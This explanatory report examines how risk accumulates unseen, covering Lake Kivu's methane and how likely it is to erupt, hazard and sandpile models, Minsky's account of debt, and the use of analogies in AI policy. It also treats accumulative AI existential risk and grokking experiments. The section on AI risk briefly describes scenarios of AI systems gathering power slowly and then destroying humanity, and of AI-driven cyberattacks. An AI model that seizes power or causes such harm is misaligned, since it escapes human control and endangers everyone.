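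The gas in Lake Kivu stays down because seasonal mixing reaches only about the top 65 m. *Stratification, mixing and transport processes in Lake Kivu* describes how the density below that depth rises in steps, reaching 1,002 kg per cubic metre at the bottom, compared with 998 at the surface. The lake physicist Alfred Wüest told Knowable Magazine to imagine the water "sitting there for thousands of years and doing nothing".

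As at Nyos, methane adds a disproportionate amount of pressure for its quantity. The deep water contains about five times as many carbon dioxide molecules as methane molecules, but methane supplies more than four-fifths of the two gases' combined pressure. A rise in methane would therefore bring the lake much closer to saturation than the same percentage rise in carbon dioxide.

In 2005 Schmid and colleagues reported that methane had risen by about 15% between Tietze's survey and measurements that Halbwachs and Tochon made in 2003. They warned that the lake could reach saturation this century if the trend continued. Mouhamed and colleagues give 2090 as the date of the predicted eruption.

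The governments took the warning seriously, and in 2017 Rwanda's monitoring programme for the lake began to organise a comparison of measuring methods. Bärenbold and colleagues published the results in 2020 in *No increasing risk of a limnic eruption at Lake Kivu*. Over a few days in March 2018, three teams measured the gas at about the same place:

- A Swiss team drew water up through a hose and analysed it on the spot with a mass spectrometer, with an error of up to 10% for methane and 5% for carbon dioxide.
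- A German team lowered gas-tight bags, filled them at depth and analysed the contents on shore. Its error in the deep water was up to 5% for methane and 6% for carbon dioxide.
- A French team lowered a laser sensor that measured methane directly in the lake. Its error was 33%, and it worked only down to 150 m.

The company that runs the gas-fired power plant on the lake also took measurements but chose not to be part of the publication.

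| Survey | Methane, whole lake | Methane, 260 to 480 m | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tietze, 1974 | about 60 km³ | not given | 5% |
| Halbwachs and Tochon, 2003 | 65.1 km³ | 44.7 km³ | 4% |
| Three teams, 2018 | 62.2 km³ | 41.5 km³ | 5 to 10% in deep water |

The 2018 result falls between the other two. Bärenbold and colleagues conclude that the apparent rise came mostly from measurement error and that the gas content is nearly steady.

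The case against the rise in methane that Schmid and colleagues proposed is good, though it depends mainly on the German team's measurement. At the rate they proposed, methane in the deep water should have grown by 5 to 10% after 2003, to between 47 and 49 km³. The German team found 40.9 ± 2.0 km³, which is clearly below that range. The Swiss team found 42.2 ± 4.8 km³, the top of which just reaches 47.

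The deep water was also far from saturation. The highest level was about 50%, or 57% at the upper limit of error, at a depth of 320 m. By the method used earlier for Nyos, water from that depth would have to rise about 165 m before bubbles formed, or 140 m at the upper limit, compared with 58 m at Nyos in 2001. Even if the level rose steadily by 15% every 30 years, the water would take at least 150 years to go from 50% to saturation. The forecast for this century must therefore have depended on the computer model of the lake as well as the measured rise.

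### A stock that may level off

If a lake loses more gas as its stock grows, the stock rises only until the losses match the supply. When the losses are proportional to the stock, it settles at:

S = F · τ

The gas stock in a lake levels off at S = Fτ, where F is the yearly supply and τ is the average time that gas stays in the lake. At Kivu, τ is about 1,000 years for the deep water, so a steady 62 km³ of methane would need a supply of roughly 0.06 km³ a year. If S is below the eruption threshold, the lake will never erupt without an outside trigger, however long gas flows in, and extending the early rise in a straight line would produce a false alarm. But not every stock levels off before it reaches the threshold. At Nyos, gas was still building up at a constant rate when engineers began to remove it.

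The surveys that found no measurable rise in gas at Lake Kivu could have missed a slow one. Saboorian-Jooybari and Hassanzadeh simulated the lake from 2024 to 2524 and found almost no change in carbon dioxide, but the average methane concentration in the deep water rose from 16.7 to 19.5 moles per cubic metre in 200 years and to 22.2 in 500. At that pace, methane would have increased by less than 4% between 1974 and 2018, too little for the surveys to detect. After 500 years the water would still be well short of saturation, and its layers would be about as stable as they are now.

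This simulation is weaker evidence than a new survey would be. Its settings come from an earlier model that researchers had adjusted to match the measured profiles, assuming the lake would stay close to steady. Saboorian-Jooybari and Hassanzadeh criticise the 2005 model because it was fitted to data that seemed to rise, but their own simulation has the opposite bias. The simulation also leaves out Kabuno Bay, a nearly separate basin in the north, and keeps the climate and volcanic activity constant for five centuries. The energy company Alfajiri Energy paid for part of the work.

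### The volcano beside the lake

A lake at half saturation can still erupt if something lifts enough of its deep water, and the active volcano Nyiragongo is just north of Kivu. In January 2002, its lava flowed into the lake. Scientists surveyed the water three weeks later and reported in *Response of Lake Kivu stratification to lava inflow and climate warming* that traces of the lava reached down to 100 m, but the gas-rich layers below had not warmed substantially or lost their structure. They concluded that future eruptions of similar size should not release the gas by heating the water.

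This natural experiment was useful but mild, because the lava came in from the shore and stopped well above the richest gas, which lies below about 260 m. An eruption through the deep lake bed would heat and lift the gas-rich water directly. Volcanic structures on the lake floor show that such eruptions were frequent in the recent geological past, and Bärenbold and colleagues do not rule out that another could release the gas. Eawag considers a disaster very unlikely at present but possible after an eruption within the lake.

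Nyiragongo erupted again on 22 May 2021. Scientists had called for vigilance because the lava lake in its crater had reached a critical level, but according to *Scientific response to the 2021 eruption of Nyiragongo*, they were surprised when cracks opened on its flanks. Lava destroyed or damaged more than 1,000 homes. In the following days, earthquakes struck beneath the city of Goma and Lake Kivu, and people feared that magma would break through in the city. Some also feared a gas eruption, but none occurred.

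Magma from Nyiragongo can travel sideways underground, beneath Goma and Lake Kivu. *Precursor-free eruption triggered by edifice rupture at Nyiragongo volcano* explains that instruments can track this movement once it starts, but that it remains hard to predict whether, where and when the magma will erupt. Regular gas measurements at Kivu can show how large a disturbance it would take to release the lake's gas, but they cannot be used to predict that disturbance.

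### Taking the methane out

Removing gas from Lake Kivu would make it safer whatever the trigger, and the gas is also worth money. A 26-megawatt power plant that burns methane from the lake joined Rwanda's grid in December 2015. By March 2018 the plant had extracted less than 0.2 km³ of methane, or at most 0.09 km³ a year. The lake seems to gain about 0.06 km³ a year, so one plant may do little more than stop the stock from growing. Ten times that capacity, which is within the range of current projections, could use up most of the methane in the deep water in about fifty years. Bärenbold and colleagues therefore doubt that the lake can be a lasting source of energy.

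The Congolese side also has plans for extraction. In August 2026, people living near a proposed gas block around the island of Idjwi sent the hydrocarbons ministry a list of demands, according to allAfrica's *Les communautés d'Idjwi exigent d'être associées à l'exploitation du gaz méthane* (2026). They want a say at every stage and want any operator to consider the project's social and environmental effects on the island.

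## General models of risk that builds up unseen

A long record without disasters can be very weak evidence of safety when a danger is growing, though it is usually a good reason to feel safe. At Lake Nyos, nobody had recorded a deadly eruption before August 1986.

### Fifty quiet years

Suppose a stock grows steadily from zero and would reach its threshold after 100 years. About ten disturbances a year strike it at random, most of them small. The push needed to start a release is largest when the stock is empty and falls in a straight line to zero at the threshold. Suppose also that the sizes of the disturbances follow an exponential distribution, in which large ones are much rarer than small ones, and that the average one is a tenth of the push needed at the start. The chance that a given disturbance in year t is big enough is then exp(−10(1 − t/100)). Ten disturbances a year give a hazard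 rate of:

h(t) = 10 · exp(−10(1 − t/100)) per year

The numbers are made up for illustration and would fit Nyos badly. Saturation in the lake's bottom water rose from 50% to 73% between 1990 and 2001, and Nyos did not erupt in those years. If the hazard at each level of saturation were as assumed here, the chance of that would have been only about 6%.

The hazard starts at about 1 in 2,200 per year and grows by roughly a tenth every year, to 0.067 per year in year 50 and 0.18 in year 60. To get the chance of passing through a period without a release, we add up the hazard over the period and take e to the power of minus that sum. For the first fifty years:

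H = 100 · (e⁻⁵ − e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.669, so the chance of no release is e^(−0.669) ≈ 51%

For the ten years after that:

H = 100 · (e⁻⁴ − e⁻⁵) ≈ 1.158, so the chance of a release is 1 − e^(−1.158) ≈ 69%

Fifty quiet years are therefore unremarkable in this model, and yet a release in the next ten is more likely than not.

Somebody who knew only about the quiet years would get a much lower figure. The usual tool is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that the chance of a release is the same every year and that, before any evidence, all values of that chance are equally likely. After n quiet years, the chance that the next m are quiet too is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1):

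51/61 ≈ 84%, so the chance of a release is about 16%

Laplace's rule fails here because the rate is not constant. Each further quiet year lowers its estimate while the real hazard goes up.

The stock in this model also hardly ever reaches the threshold at which it would release without a trigger. More than 99% of releases come before year 70, because a large enough disturbance occurs long before the stock reaches that threshold. Anyone who waited for the stock to approach 100% before acting would nearly always be too late.

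A leak can keep the hazard much lower. Suppose the supply is the same but each unit stays for only 30 years on average. The stock then levels off at 30% of the threshold, and the hazard never rises above 0.009 per year. The methane in Lake Kivu may have levelled off in this way, well below saturation. A stock that levels off can still be dangerous if the level is high. If it stopped growing in year 50, halfway to its threshold, it would keep its hazard of 0.067 per year indefinitely.

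| What we assume | Chance of a release in the ten years after fifty quiet ones |
|---|---|
| The stock keeps growing | 69% |
| The stock stops growing at year 50 | 49% |
| The stock either grows or leaks, with equal odds at the start | 29% |
| The yearly chance is constant but unknown (Laplace) | 16% |
| The stock leaks and levels off at 30% | 5% |

The 29% counts the quiet years as evidence. A leaking stock would have an 88% chance of staying quiet for fifty years, and a growing one a 51% chance. Fifty quiet years therefore shift even odds to only about 63% in favour of the leak. We would learn more from measuring the stock twice, a few years apart.

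### Disasters that incubate

The British sociologist Barry Turner found this kind of build-up inside organisations when he read the official inquiry reports on 84 British accidents. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) describes an "incubation" stage in which warning signs accumulate unnoticed until an event sets off the disaster. Some of the preconditions had been present for years, according to a summary of the work on the blog Leadership Reverie (2022). During incubation, the gap grows between an organisation's real state and what its people believe that state to be.

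One of Turner's cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966 and killed 144 people. The heap was visible on the hillside, and local officials had written to the coal board about the danger to the school. The people in charge at Aberfan missed the danger because of what they believed, whereas the gas at Nyos was out of sight.

Turner's evidence has a gap that matters for any theory of this type, because inquiries examine only organisations that have had a disaster. Plenty of other organisations presumably had the same muddles and mistaken beliefs and came to no harm. The 84 reports can show that disasters have long preludes, but we cannot use them to estimate how often such a prelude ends in disaster.

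According to *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on Turner's influence, the psychologist James Reason developed the idea further in *Human Error* (1990). Reason distinguished the active errors of operators from latent errors in management and design, which can go undetected for a long time. In his "Swiss cheese" model, an accident happens when the holes in several layers of protection line up. If four independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all four fail together once in 10,000 tries. If neglect slowly raises each failure rate to 30%, they fail together about once in 120 tries. The danger has grown about eightyfold, but on most days nobody would notice because at least one safeguard still works. This model is close to the hazard model, except that it has no mechanism that makes the release self-reinforcing.

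### Debt, fire and enforced calm

The American economist Hyman Minsky (1992) argues in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* that financial risk grows during calm periods. He sorts borrowers by whether their income covers their debt payments. Hedge borrowers can pay both interest and principal from income. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but must take out new loans when the old ones fall due, and Ponzi borrowers must borrow or sell assets even to pay the interest. An economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers tends to settle down after a disturbance, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify it. Minsky argues that economies drift from the stable mix to the unstable one over a long run of good years.

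A rise in interest rates can be enough to start the release. A hypothetical company that earns 100 a year and owes 1,000 at 6% pays 60 a year in interest and counts as a speculative borrower. If the central bank tightens credit to fight inflation and the company's rate rises to 11%, its yearly interest becomes 110, which is more than it earns. It is now a Ponzi borrower, though it has borrowed nothing more, and it has to sell assets. When many companies do so at once, prices fall, which weakens the next group of borrowers and forces them to sell as well.

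Minsky's theory has a stock, a fairly small trigger and a release that feeds on itself, but the stock grows for a different reason than it does at Nyos. The springs under the lake supply gas at the same rate whether or not the lake is quiet, while Minsky's lenders and borrowers take more risk because the recent past has been good. The hazard in such a market would therefore rise faster with each quiet year than in the model above. The debts are on paper for anyone to read, but people cannot see the future income that decides whether a borrower will turn out to be hedge or Ponzi.

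Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adds a reason why nobody corrects such a build-up. Banks held less and less cash over decades of deregulation, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortfalls did not lead to the failures that might have brought in stricter rules. Because the system could absorb these shortfalls, its declining resilience went unnoticed until little was left. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a given shock, which is similar to estimating how far a lake's deep water would have to rise before bubbles formed.

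The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth argued in 2011 that when governments suppress small ups and downs in markets or politics, risks build up out of sight, and that a longer calm leads to a worse blow-up. They applied this to the financial crisis and to the uprisings that had just begun in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Taleb later said, "You don't avoid having big fires by avoiding small fires," in The Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014).

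This is hard to apply to politics because nobody can measure suppressed tension. A collapse in a calm country seems to confirm the theory, but continued calm can't refute it, because the country may still collapse later. Taleb told Knowledge at Wharton that people who knew the region well could have predicted the uprisings, which would mean that the danger was hidden only from outsiders. That may be true, but it is easy to say afterwards, and a list of forecasts made beforehand, including the wrong ones, would make it more convincing.

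Real fires support the idea better, because foresters can measure the fuel. In the dry pine forests of the western United States, low fires used to burn off litter and young trees every few years or decades. From 1935 the US Forest Service aimed to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Dead wood and saplings built up, and flames that would once have stayed near the ground could climb into the treetops. This reasoning does not apply to many high, cool forests, which burned rarely and severely long before anyone fought fires there. Hot, dry weather also makes fires worse whatever the amount of fuel.

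Small gas releases at Lake Hule, another crater lake, prevent a buildup much as low fires clear a forest's undergrowth. Lake Nyos had no such releases, although nobody was suppressing them, so gas built up. The degassing pipes at Nyos now serve roughly the same purpose as the fires foresters set deliberately in safe weather.

| Case | What accumulates | Why people miss it | How a release feeds itself |
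|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Nyos | dissolved gas | nobody had sampled the deep water | rising bubbles drag up more gas-rich water |
| Turner | faults and mistaken beliefs | people read the signs to fit what they already believe | the theory does not require it |
| Minsky | debts that depend on new borrowing | good years make them look sound | forced sales push prices down |
| Taleb and Blyth | suppressed tension | calm looks like stability | differs from case to case |
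| Fire suppression | dead wood and young trees | they often don't, since fuel is visible | heat dries and lights the fuel nearby |

### The sandpile, where the stock says little

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a model in which the size of the next event is almost unrelated to how much has accumulated. A computer drops grains one at a time onto random squares of a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours. If a neighbour then holds four, it topples too, and the avalanche continues until every square holds fewer than four. Grains that fall off the edge of the grid are lost.

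After a while the grid settles at an average of about 2.1 grains per square. From then on, each new grain may move nothing or start an avalanche across the whole grid. Avalanches become rarer in a regular proportion as they get larger, and they have no typical size. Earthquakes follow a similar rule, becoming about ten times rarer with each step up the magnitude scale.

In the sandpile, as in Lake Nyos, a tiny trigger can start a release that feeds on itself. But large and small avalanches start from nearly the same total amount of sand, so measuring that total would not help forecast their size. A full map of the sand on every square would help, but people seldom have one outside a computer simulation. Removing some of the sand would not make the pile safer for long, because it would soon build back up to the same state. In Lake Nyos, by contrast, the amount of dissolved gas limits how much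 can escape, and removing gas makes the lake safer for as long as the gas stays out.

The two also leave different records. A sandpile produces small avalanches all the time, and once it has settled, its chance of a large one stays about the same from year to year, so Laplace's rule would work reasonably well. A lake like Nyos can go centuries without an event. A record of many small events and a few large ones therefore suggests a sandpile, but a record with no events is harder to interpret, since it is consistent with a growing stock, a leaking one or no stock at all.

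### What early-warning signals can detect

Some systems do give notice before they tip. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small knocks. A simple equation shows what an observer would see:

x(next) = α · x(now) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its resting state, and α is the share of a disturbance that remains at the next measurement. Far from the tipping point α is small, and close to it α approaches 1. The variance of x, a measure of how widely it swings, is:

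variance = σ²/(1 − α²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With α at 0.5, the swings have a variance 1.3 times that of the noise. At 0.9 it is 5 times, and at 0.99 it is 50 times. Each measurement also comes to resemble the one before. An observer can look for both changes without knowing what is driving the system, which is the great attraction of the method.

Detecting early warning signals requires frequent measurements of the right quantity over a long period, and the system must approach its tipping point slowly compared with how fast it recovers from disturbances. Even then, the signals don't show when the system will reach that point. They can appear for other reasons, such as noisier weather. They can also be absent when a large shock triggers an abrupt change before the system gets near its tipping point, which is how nearly all the releases in the hazard model happen.

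Scheffer's signals detect a system's declining ability to recover from small disturbances. At Lake Nyos, the dissolved gas made the deep water heavier, so the lake recovered increasingly well from small disturbances until bubbles could form. The signals would therefore probably have indicated that the danger was falling, even though a larger disturbance could still release the gas.

### What makes an argument by analogy good

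The resemblances among lakes, banks and forests support very little by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example in which swans share a colour and lines share a length, two relations with the same logical form. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that lines of the same length do. Counting similarities would give this argument some weight, though it deserves none.

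The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, the likenesses between two cases, from vertical relations, which connect the features within one case. Her main requirement was that the vertical relations be causal, meaning that the features the two cases share must help cause the further feature we want to infer. She also required that the cases share observable properties and that the second not be known to lack any essential property of the first. For example, scientists once treated heat as a fluid, but on Hesse's account they had to abandon the analogy once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

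Hesse's rules are a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Laboratory electricity was also drawn to metal points, and he asked whether lightning would be too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and this attraction, but lightning turned out to share it. Franklin did not treat the list as proof, however, and wrote "Let the experiment be made."

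Paul Bartha's more recent account sets two conditions for a good argument by analogy. In the known case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature being inferred, and the new case must have no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding. More similarity does not always strengthen the argument. For example, microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes can be used to argue for life on Mars. The argument is better for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for today's frozen Mars, even though the planet was probably warmer then and so less like Antarctica. Cold makes life harder, so a shared cold climate counts against the conclusion that Mars had life too.

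The gas stored in Lake Nyos and the self-feeding plume explain why a small disturbance could do so much harm. Concealment explains only why people were living in the valley and why no one had installed a degassing pipe. Evidence that a danger is hidden therefore cannot show that its release would be large.

Some analogies are meant to raise the probability of a conclusion, but many are meant only to show that an idea is worth investigating. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, similarly distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones. An analogy with Lake Nyos can justify taking measurements to look for a hidden buildup even when it is far too weak to justify a forecast.

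### Analogies in AI policy

AI policy uses many comparisons that would be unlikely to pass Hesse's test. Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in *AI is Like…* for the Institute for Law & AI, including comparisons to a brain, a weapon, electricity and a blurry picture of the web. The closest to Lake Nyos is the "algorithmic black swan", a source of unanticipated risks. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) lists several catalogues that researchers have produced since.

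Maas argues that such comparisons influence policy at every stage, from what engineers build to how judges rule. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns condemned cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Rejecting its comparison between people and machines helped turn Soviet research away from thinking machines for decades. The effect on voters may be smaller. In a 2011 experiment, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing than those who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups still wanted law and order.

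Maas holds that an analogy can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is sensible for slogans, but it is too lenient when people use an analogy to make predictions. If someone infers from an analogy that a danger will give no warning, events can prove the inference false.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models appear to dominate AI governance proposals on catastrophic and international risks, even though AI has uses across the whole economy and nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) bases the comparison on consequences "rather than physics". That is a weakness on Hesse's test, because nuclear controls work partly through physics. A bomb needs rare materials, whereas people can copy a trained model cheaply once it is public.

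*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for choosing the nuclear case. One is that AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence, which makes the comparison easier to explain but no more likely to be true. Another is that the stakes are similar. The best is that rival superpowers reached agreements they could verify. That reason rests on how governments behave, and governments are the actors in both cases, but no one has yet shown that inspectors could count AI systems as they count missiles.

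### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

The AI theory most like a limnic eruption is the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive route, a very powerful AI causes one abrupt disaster, as in the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

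Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has destroyed trust, and household devices are full of security holes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments lack the public trust they need to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

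Kasirzadeh's theory has a threshold, a trigger and a self-reinforcing release in which each failing system brings down others. The stock, lost resilience, is hard to measure because it has no unit, and she leaves the job of setting critical thresholds to other work. Most of the harms in her story are public knowledge, so the unnoticed part would be how they add up. The theory allows for a "modest perturbation" as the trigger, but the story uses blackouts across three continents. These would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so we can't tell from the story how much the earlier weakening contributed.

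Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to every economy. That example supports the claim that shocks spread, but is weaker support for the claim that collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and names early-warning signals for a system near its threshold as an open problem. If society behaves like Lake Nyos in the years before 1986, it may not show the signals Scheffer describes.

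*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) cites her theory as related but describes a risk that needs no sudden release. In this account, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work. This danger may well be serious, but Lake Nyos is the wrong model for it.

Vredenburgh accepts the accumulative route and concludes that it may never produce the bad but survivable AI accident that some philosophers hope would persuade governments to stop in time. A system may instead absorb every shock until it reaches its tipping point. Vredenburgh also concludes that the precautionary principle, under which governments should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, may not help, because no single new AI system adds enough risk for it to apply. In the hazard model, similarly, the hazard grows by only a tenth in any one year,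 but about 400-fold in sixty years.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, to whom Vredenburgh was responding, agree that this is a problem in politics. They add that the two routes can overlap, since AI systems might gather power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. On precaution, they reply that each year's development makes the next year's more likely, so a government should count that future risk too, and that a steadily rising risk must eventually cross any limit the principle sets. The logic is right, but a regulator who can't measure the stock still wouldn't know when the risk had crossed that limit.

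Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sharper criticism that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, as if people would watch their society decay and do nothing. Yet workers smashed machines in England in 1811 and again in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America has demanded rules on AI in film and television. Jedlička overstates the case a little, because Kasirzadeh's theory allows for partial recoveries and includes a decline in society's capacity to correct itself. But Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how strong that capacity is, and in the hazard model a leak, which plays the same role, cut the chance of release from 69% to 5%.

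It is uncertain how much of the accumulated risk resistance to automation would remove. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example in which fear for jobs led to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. More often, unrest has delayed automation. Jedlička also expects that resistance could turn into violent conflict before any very powerful AI exists, in which case the reaction to the danger would trigger the collapse.

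## Experiments on abilities and tendencies that AI models do not show

Researchers who train an AI model can save copies during training and examine each one to see whether an ability or a flaw was growing before any test revealed it. Nobody can do this for a society or a banking system.

### Learning that arrives late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table contained division modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn the pattern only from the table. They trained it on half the entries and tested it on the other half.

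Power and colleagues trained a network that, within 1,000 steps, got nearly all the training entries right but did no better than chance on entries it had not seen. This usually means a network has memorised its examples and will learn little more. Test accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000, then rose to nearly perfect near step 1,000,000. They named this late success "grokking".

The wait grew quickly as the amount of training data fell. For one table, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50%. The networks never learned some other tables within the step limit, even with 95% of the entries. A flat test score therefore couldn't be used to tell whether an ability would appear later.

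Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, investigated whether a network makes progress while its score is flat or finds the answer by chance. They gave networks long strings of random bits in which only a few positions mattered, for example 3 out of 50. The network had to say whether the number of ones in those positions was odd or even. A network that has identified only two of the three positions can do no better than guessing, so partial progress does not raise its score.

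If the networks had been searching at random, a few would have found the solution early by chance, but none did in a million runs. Their weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, had been moving towards the solution throughout.

For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues could write down the growth exactly. The bits fall into k equal groups with one relevant bit in each, and every weight starts at 1. The weights on the irrelevant bits stay there. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, so they all follow:

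dw/dt = w^(k−1)

With three groups, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), where t runs from 0 to 1. If each group has 100 bits, the error changes roughly as follows.

| Time t | Weight on each relevant bit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |

By the halfway point the relevant weights have doubled, but the error has hardly changed because 99 irrelevant bits in each group still mask the relevant one. The relevant weights also grow at an increasing rate, since each one speeds up the growth of the others. Gas entered Lake Nyos at a constant rate, so this hidden growth would be harder to extrapolate than the build-up of gas in the lake.

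### One network, step by step

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what was building up inside a network that grokked addition modulo 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, where the ordinary sum is 126 and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

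The finished network treated numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotating. It gave each possible answer c a score close to a sum of five waves:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For 55 + 71, the correct answer makes a + b − c equal to 113. Each of the five cosines is then 1, so the score is 5. For the wrong answer 14, the cosines partly cancel and add to about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance collapsed. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

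They then went back through the training run with two new measures. One was how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and the other was how well it did on the training pairs without them. Training went through three phases, counted in epochs, or passes through the training data:

1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
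2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it came to depend on them more and more. Its ordinary error on both training and test pairs stayed flat.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and the test error suddenly fell.

Weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the weights, drove this change. Adding on a circle takes smaller weights than memorising thousands of pairs, so the circular method gradually replaced memorisation. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised.

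This experiment is the closest laboratory match to an unnoticed buildup. The model developed a working method over 8,000 epochs, while the usual scores did not reveal it. But no outside disturbance triggered the final change. It came as the researchers continued training, as if Lake Nyos had filled with gas until it began to bubble by itself.

The hidden measures were also much easier to find afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier copies. Someone watching at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to look for, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the change would happen.

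### Forecasting the change

Later work has made some progress on timing. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks an internal quantity that falls as a network's activity concentrates in fewer patterns. Networks that differed only in their random starting point grokked when this quantity reached nearly the same level, within about 3%, although some took 2.9 times as many steps as others to reach it. A lake likewise saturates at a fixed threshold after a length of time that can vary.

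Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the emergence of induction before it appeared and then scored the predictions. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, a network that has seen "A B" and meets "A" again predicts "B". Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word. In 30 small language models, this component appeared a median of 975 steps before induction did, a warning of about 15% of the training run. The ordinary training error gave only 50 steps of warning.

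Across all experiments, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appeared. If the sign appeared at step 5,000, Howe's rule would predict induction at about step 5,950, and almost certainly between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule was correct in all five runs of a final test with a new training setting.

Howe also tried to make the forecast fail. In an artificial language where looking back at the previous word was useful for another reason, the alarm went off falsely for all ten networks that could not develop induction. A combined alarm that also required the first small improvements in behaviour gave no false warnings.

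Howe's result is encouraging, but it covers one ability in small models, and researchers already knew that ability's precursor. As Howe points out, nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that would cause concern. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it has no similar runs from which to learn the usual delay.

### How common the delay is

The evidence is weaker for larger models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They report that its error on some groups of training text levelled off well before its scores on related test questions rose, and that the timing varied by subject. While the error was level, the model also began to process different texts through more similar sets of internal components.

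Some of the sharpness probably comes from the method, because Li and colleagues grouped test questions by when the model started to answer them reliably, and any group chosen that way will show a jump at that point. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two other problems. Li and colleagues gave each copy of the model some extra training before testing it, which could have affected the results, and they had no separate set of unseen examples.

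Muckatira and colleagues ran a cleaner test on much smaller models, with 35 million to 130 million weights. They compared grammar questions whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with questions whose key phrase had not. On five of six kinds of question, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first, and on the sixth there was no delay. All this happened within 2,000 training steps, so the delays were small compared with the thousandfold delay in the division table.

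Grokking also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it in image and language tasks and eliminated it in arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappears with enough training data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of model sizes that reliably show a delay shrinks as the arithmetic table gets bigger. These experiments show that an ability can build up unseen, but not that large language models usually learn this way.

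### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

A separate dispute concerns finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Versions with 100 million to 13 billion weights added multi-digit numbers about as well as chance, but performance jumped above that size.

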